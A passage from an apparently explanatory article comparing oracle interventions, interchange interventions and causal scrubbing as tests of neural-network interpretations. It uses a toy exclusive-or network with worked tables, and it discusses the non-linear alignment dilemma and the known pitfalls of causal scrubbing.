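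- In an oracle intervention, it is the true c1.

The network answers correctly when both features are right (0.72 of inputs) or both are wrong (0.02), so both features are right in 0.72 / 0.74 = 97.3% of its correct answers. After a swap, the output matches the algorithm's prediction if the source's f1 and the base's f2 are both right or both wrong, which happens with probability 0.973² + 0.027² = 0.947. The other 5.3% of swaps fail because they pair a wrong feature from one input, where two errors had cancelled, with a right feature from the other.

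Under causal scrubbing, the resampled f1 is still right 80% of the time and is independent of f2, so accuracy stays at 0.74. The table compares the tests on this network and on six altered versions, most of them from earlier examples. The scrubbing column shows the results of resampling only f1.

| Version of the network | Accuracy before | Successful swaps of f1 | Accuracy, f1 resampled | Accuracy, true c1 in f1 |
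|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 94.7% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| f1 wrong on 10% of inputs, f2 on 20% | 0.74 | 94.7% | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| f1 always right | 0.90 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| f2's errors lie within f1's | 0.90 | 80.2% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Later layers use a second copy of f1 | 0.74 | 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| f1 stores c1 in reverse | 0.74 | 94.7% | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| f1 hides an estimate of the answer, after training on corrections | 0.74 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

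When f1 is always right, the oracle intervention changes nothing, so it can't confirm the label. The interchange test still gives strong evidence for the label, because every swap succeeds.

When f2 is wrong only where f1 is also wrong, the oracle gain is zero, but resampling reduces accuracy from 0.90 to 0.74. This keeps 60% of performance if we use accuracy in place of loss. The new f1 is right as often as the old one, so the drop in accuracy must come from breaking the link between the two features' errors, which was producing many of the right answers. The hypothesis that f1 depends only on c1 is therefore incomplete, although the label "c1" is correct. The interchange score also drops, to 80.2%, because in 11% of the network's correct answers both features are wrong.

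If the later layers use a second copy of f1, resampling f1 makes no difference and the label appears to pass. The full scrubbing procedure would catch this because the hypothesis gives the second copy no role, so the procedure would fill it in from a random input and accuracy would fall to 0.50. Swaps also catch it. Half of them succeed, but only because the source and base have the same c1 in those pairs. If the researcher counts only pairs with different values of c1, the success rate is zero.

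A feature that stores c1 in reverse passes both interchange interventions and causal scrubbing, because a copied value is already in the form that the later layers expect. This is an advantage if the researcher only wants to know whether f1 distinguishes the two values of c1, since the coding doesn't matter to that question. If the researcher also claims that a high value of f1 means c1 = 1, only the oracle intervention would show that this is wrong.

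In the last version, the oracle result is identical to the original network's, although f1 carries a hidden estimate of the answer on ordinary inputs. Swaps and resampling both reveal this because they insert f1's ordinary values, which contain the source's estimate of the answer. This is a good reason to run an interchange test alongside an oracle test in any network trained on corrections.

### The main differences

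| | Oracle intervention | Interchange intervention | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the inserted value | The known truth, converted into an activation | The network's run on another input | Runs on many inputs with the same labelled value, or on random inputs for unimportant parts |
| Prediction if the interpretation is right | Performance rises to the ceiling | The output changes to the algorithm's answer | Performance stays the same |
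| Are wrong answers informative? | Yes, the gain comes from repairing them | Usually not, because researchers leave them out | Only through the overall loss |
| Coverage of the mechanism | The edited feature and its effect on later layers | The variables matched to features, often one at a time | The whole hypothesis, including the parts it leaves out |
| True labels needed | The labelled quantity for every test input, and the correct answers | The algorithm's variables for both inputs | Enough to group inputs by labelled value, and the correct answers if the score is task loss |
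| Exposure to unnatural activations | The value and its combination with other features can both be unnatural | The value of a single neuron is natural, but the combination may not be, and learned directions add risk | Individual values are natural, but one run can combine dozens of inputs |

The three tests differ little in their need for labels. In arithmetic or an artificial grammar, a program can calculate every variable, so all three are equally easy to set up. For a concept such as tumour grade, all three need someone to annotate the images. But scrubbing needs only groups of inputs that share a grade, and an interchange intervention, unlike an oracle intervention, doesn't need a rule for turning "grade 2" into a number.

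Causal scrubbing has trouble with continuous quantities because it swaps activations only if their labelled values are exactly equal, and few people in a dataset will have the same blood pressure. Redwood Research has experimented with allowing swaps between similar values, but describes several unsolved problems with this. An oracle intervention can use any value if the researcher knows how the feature represents it.

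Unnatural activations affect all three tests. Distributed alignment search also risks finding a direction that works through a normally inactive route, which is the problem at issue in the dispute over GPT-2. Grant and colleagues describe the method as ordinary activation swapping after a change of coordinates, with one group of coordinates set aside for activity that plays no role in the algorithm. If the learned directions include some of that activity, the edit can change it too.

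### An algorithm for every network

A deeper problem with learned alignments is that, if there is no limit on their complexity, they can match any network to any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this under fairly weak assumptions. The definition of causal abstraction requires only that the alignment be reversible, not that it be a rotation or even linear.

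The exclusive-or task roughly shows why this happens. Suppose every input produces a different activation at some layer of an untrained network. A flexible enough function can identify the input from its activation, compute c1 and c2, and put them in separate coordinates. The researcher then swaps c1 and converts the coordinates back into an activation. The reverse function can choose an activation for which the network gives the predicted answer. The alignment therefore does almost all of the exclusive-or computation, and the network only needs to be able to produce each answer from *some* activation.

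Sutter and colleagues also found such alignments by training. Nonlinear alignments reached over 80% interchange accuracy on the equality task in networks with random weights, and 100% on the task of choosing between two names in randomly initialised language models. The team also aligned the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task even after training.

Restricting the alignment to linear functions avoids the general result. But there is evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear search would miss them. The researchers call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They also found that simpler alignments were enough for perfect accuracy as training progressed. This suggests running the same search on a trained and an untrained network, and giving little weight to any score that both achieve.

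Even a simple alignment may not be unique. The reversed exclusive-or feature fits both an algorithm that uses c1 and one that uses its opposite. Sutter and colleagues also cite earlier work in which many algorithms fit a single network.

Oracle interventions avoid this problem only if the rule for writing in the truth is simple. A rule that sets a neuron to its average value for c1 = 1 can do little to solve the task itself. But if a researcher trains a flexible function to turn the true c1 and the current activation into an edited activation, the function could also compute c2 and the answer. In the exclusive-or network, accuracy above the ceiling of 0.90 would reveal this, but the ceiling is less certain in most real networks.

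### What does a scrubbing score mean?

Causal scrubbing doesn't train an alignment, but it can still accept false hypotheses. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested it on artificial computations with a known structure. Causal scrubbing usually gave worse hypotheses lower scores, but there were exceptions.

The exclusive-or task provides one exception. Suppose a network ignores c2 and always outputs c1, so its accuracy is 0.50, and a researcher wrongly proposes that it outputs c2. Scrubbing then keeps c2 fixed and takes c1 from random inputs. This makes half of the network's correct answers wrong and half of its wrong answers right. Average accuracy therefore stays at 0.50, and the false hypothesis appears to preserve all of the network's performance.

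This can also happen in a network that does better than chance. If a network adds a list of numbers and its answer is always 2 too high, its average error is 2. Suppose the last number in the list is always 1 or −1, and the hypothesis is that the network ignores it. Resampling that number makes the error 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the average is still 2. Comparing the losses on individual inputs would show that both hypotheses are false.

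Causal scrubbing can never reject the hypothesis that every detail of the input matters at every step, because that hypothesis permits no replacements and so performance can't change. More generally, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) show in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* that each method they compare accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

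Redwood Research acknowledges three further limits of causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one a feature represents. A hypothesis can also leave out a part of the model that normally suppresses a useful shortcut, which makes the shortcut look more successful than it is and hides other gaps in the explanation. Finally, the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

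Causal scrubbing's score is hard to interpret. Several months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, wrote about its results, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 50% might come from an explanation that is mostly right but omits many small effects, or from one that is basically wrong. Some readers thought the method set too high a standard. Shlegeris later defended it as the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, and concluded that existing explanations of realistic networks were not very faithful. He recommended judging work on model internals by whether it helps with some further task.

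An oracle gain is easier to understand because it is a change in task performance, but it tests much less of the explanation. It leaves untested how the network computes f1 from its input, whereas causal scrubbing can check that step if the hypothesis is detailed enough to include it.

### Evidence about errors

Interchange studies usually exclude examples that the model answers incorrectly. Geiger and colleagues did this, and so did Zhang and colleagues. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to explain how a network succeeds, because an algorithm that always gives the right answer can't match the network's output on an example the network gets wrong. But it also means that even a perfect interchange score is little help in explaining why the network fails.

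Causal scrubbing counts the network's wrong answers, but only as part of a total. In the second row of the exclusive-or table, f1 and f2 have swapped error rates. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing give the same results as on the original network, 94.7% and 0.74. But correcting f1 now adds 0.06 instead of 0.16, because most of the errors come from f2. Only the oracle intervention shows which feature causes more of the network's mistakes.

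A researcher with true labels could also count how often f1 and f2 each differ from the true bits. In this network, that count and a successful interchange test would be enough to predict the gain from the oracle intervention. They often wouldn't be enough in a real network, because a feature's errors may cancel with other errors or fall on inputs where they don't affect the answer. The oracle intervention measures how many wrong answers the correction repairs.

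Interchange interventions can supply some of this evidence if the researcher chooses the inputs differently. The researcher takes a base that the network gets wrong and finds a correctly answered source with the same true c1. Copying the source's f1 into the base repairs 68% of the original exclusive-or network's errors, compared with 69% for setting f1 to its exact true value. The difference comes from sources in which both features were wrong. Because choosing the source requires knowing the base's true c1, this is an oracle intervention that takes its value from another input. It avoids turning the label into a number, and the researcher can use a source with the other value of c1 as a control.
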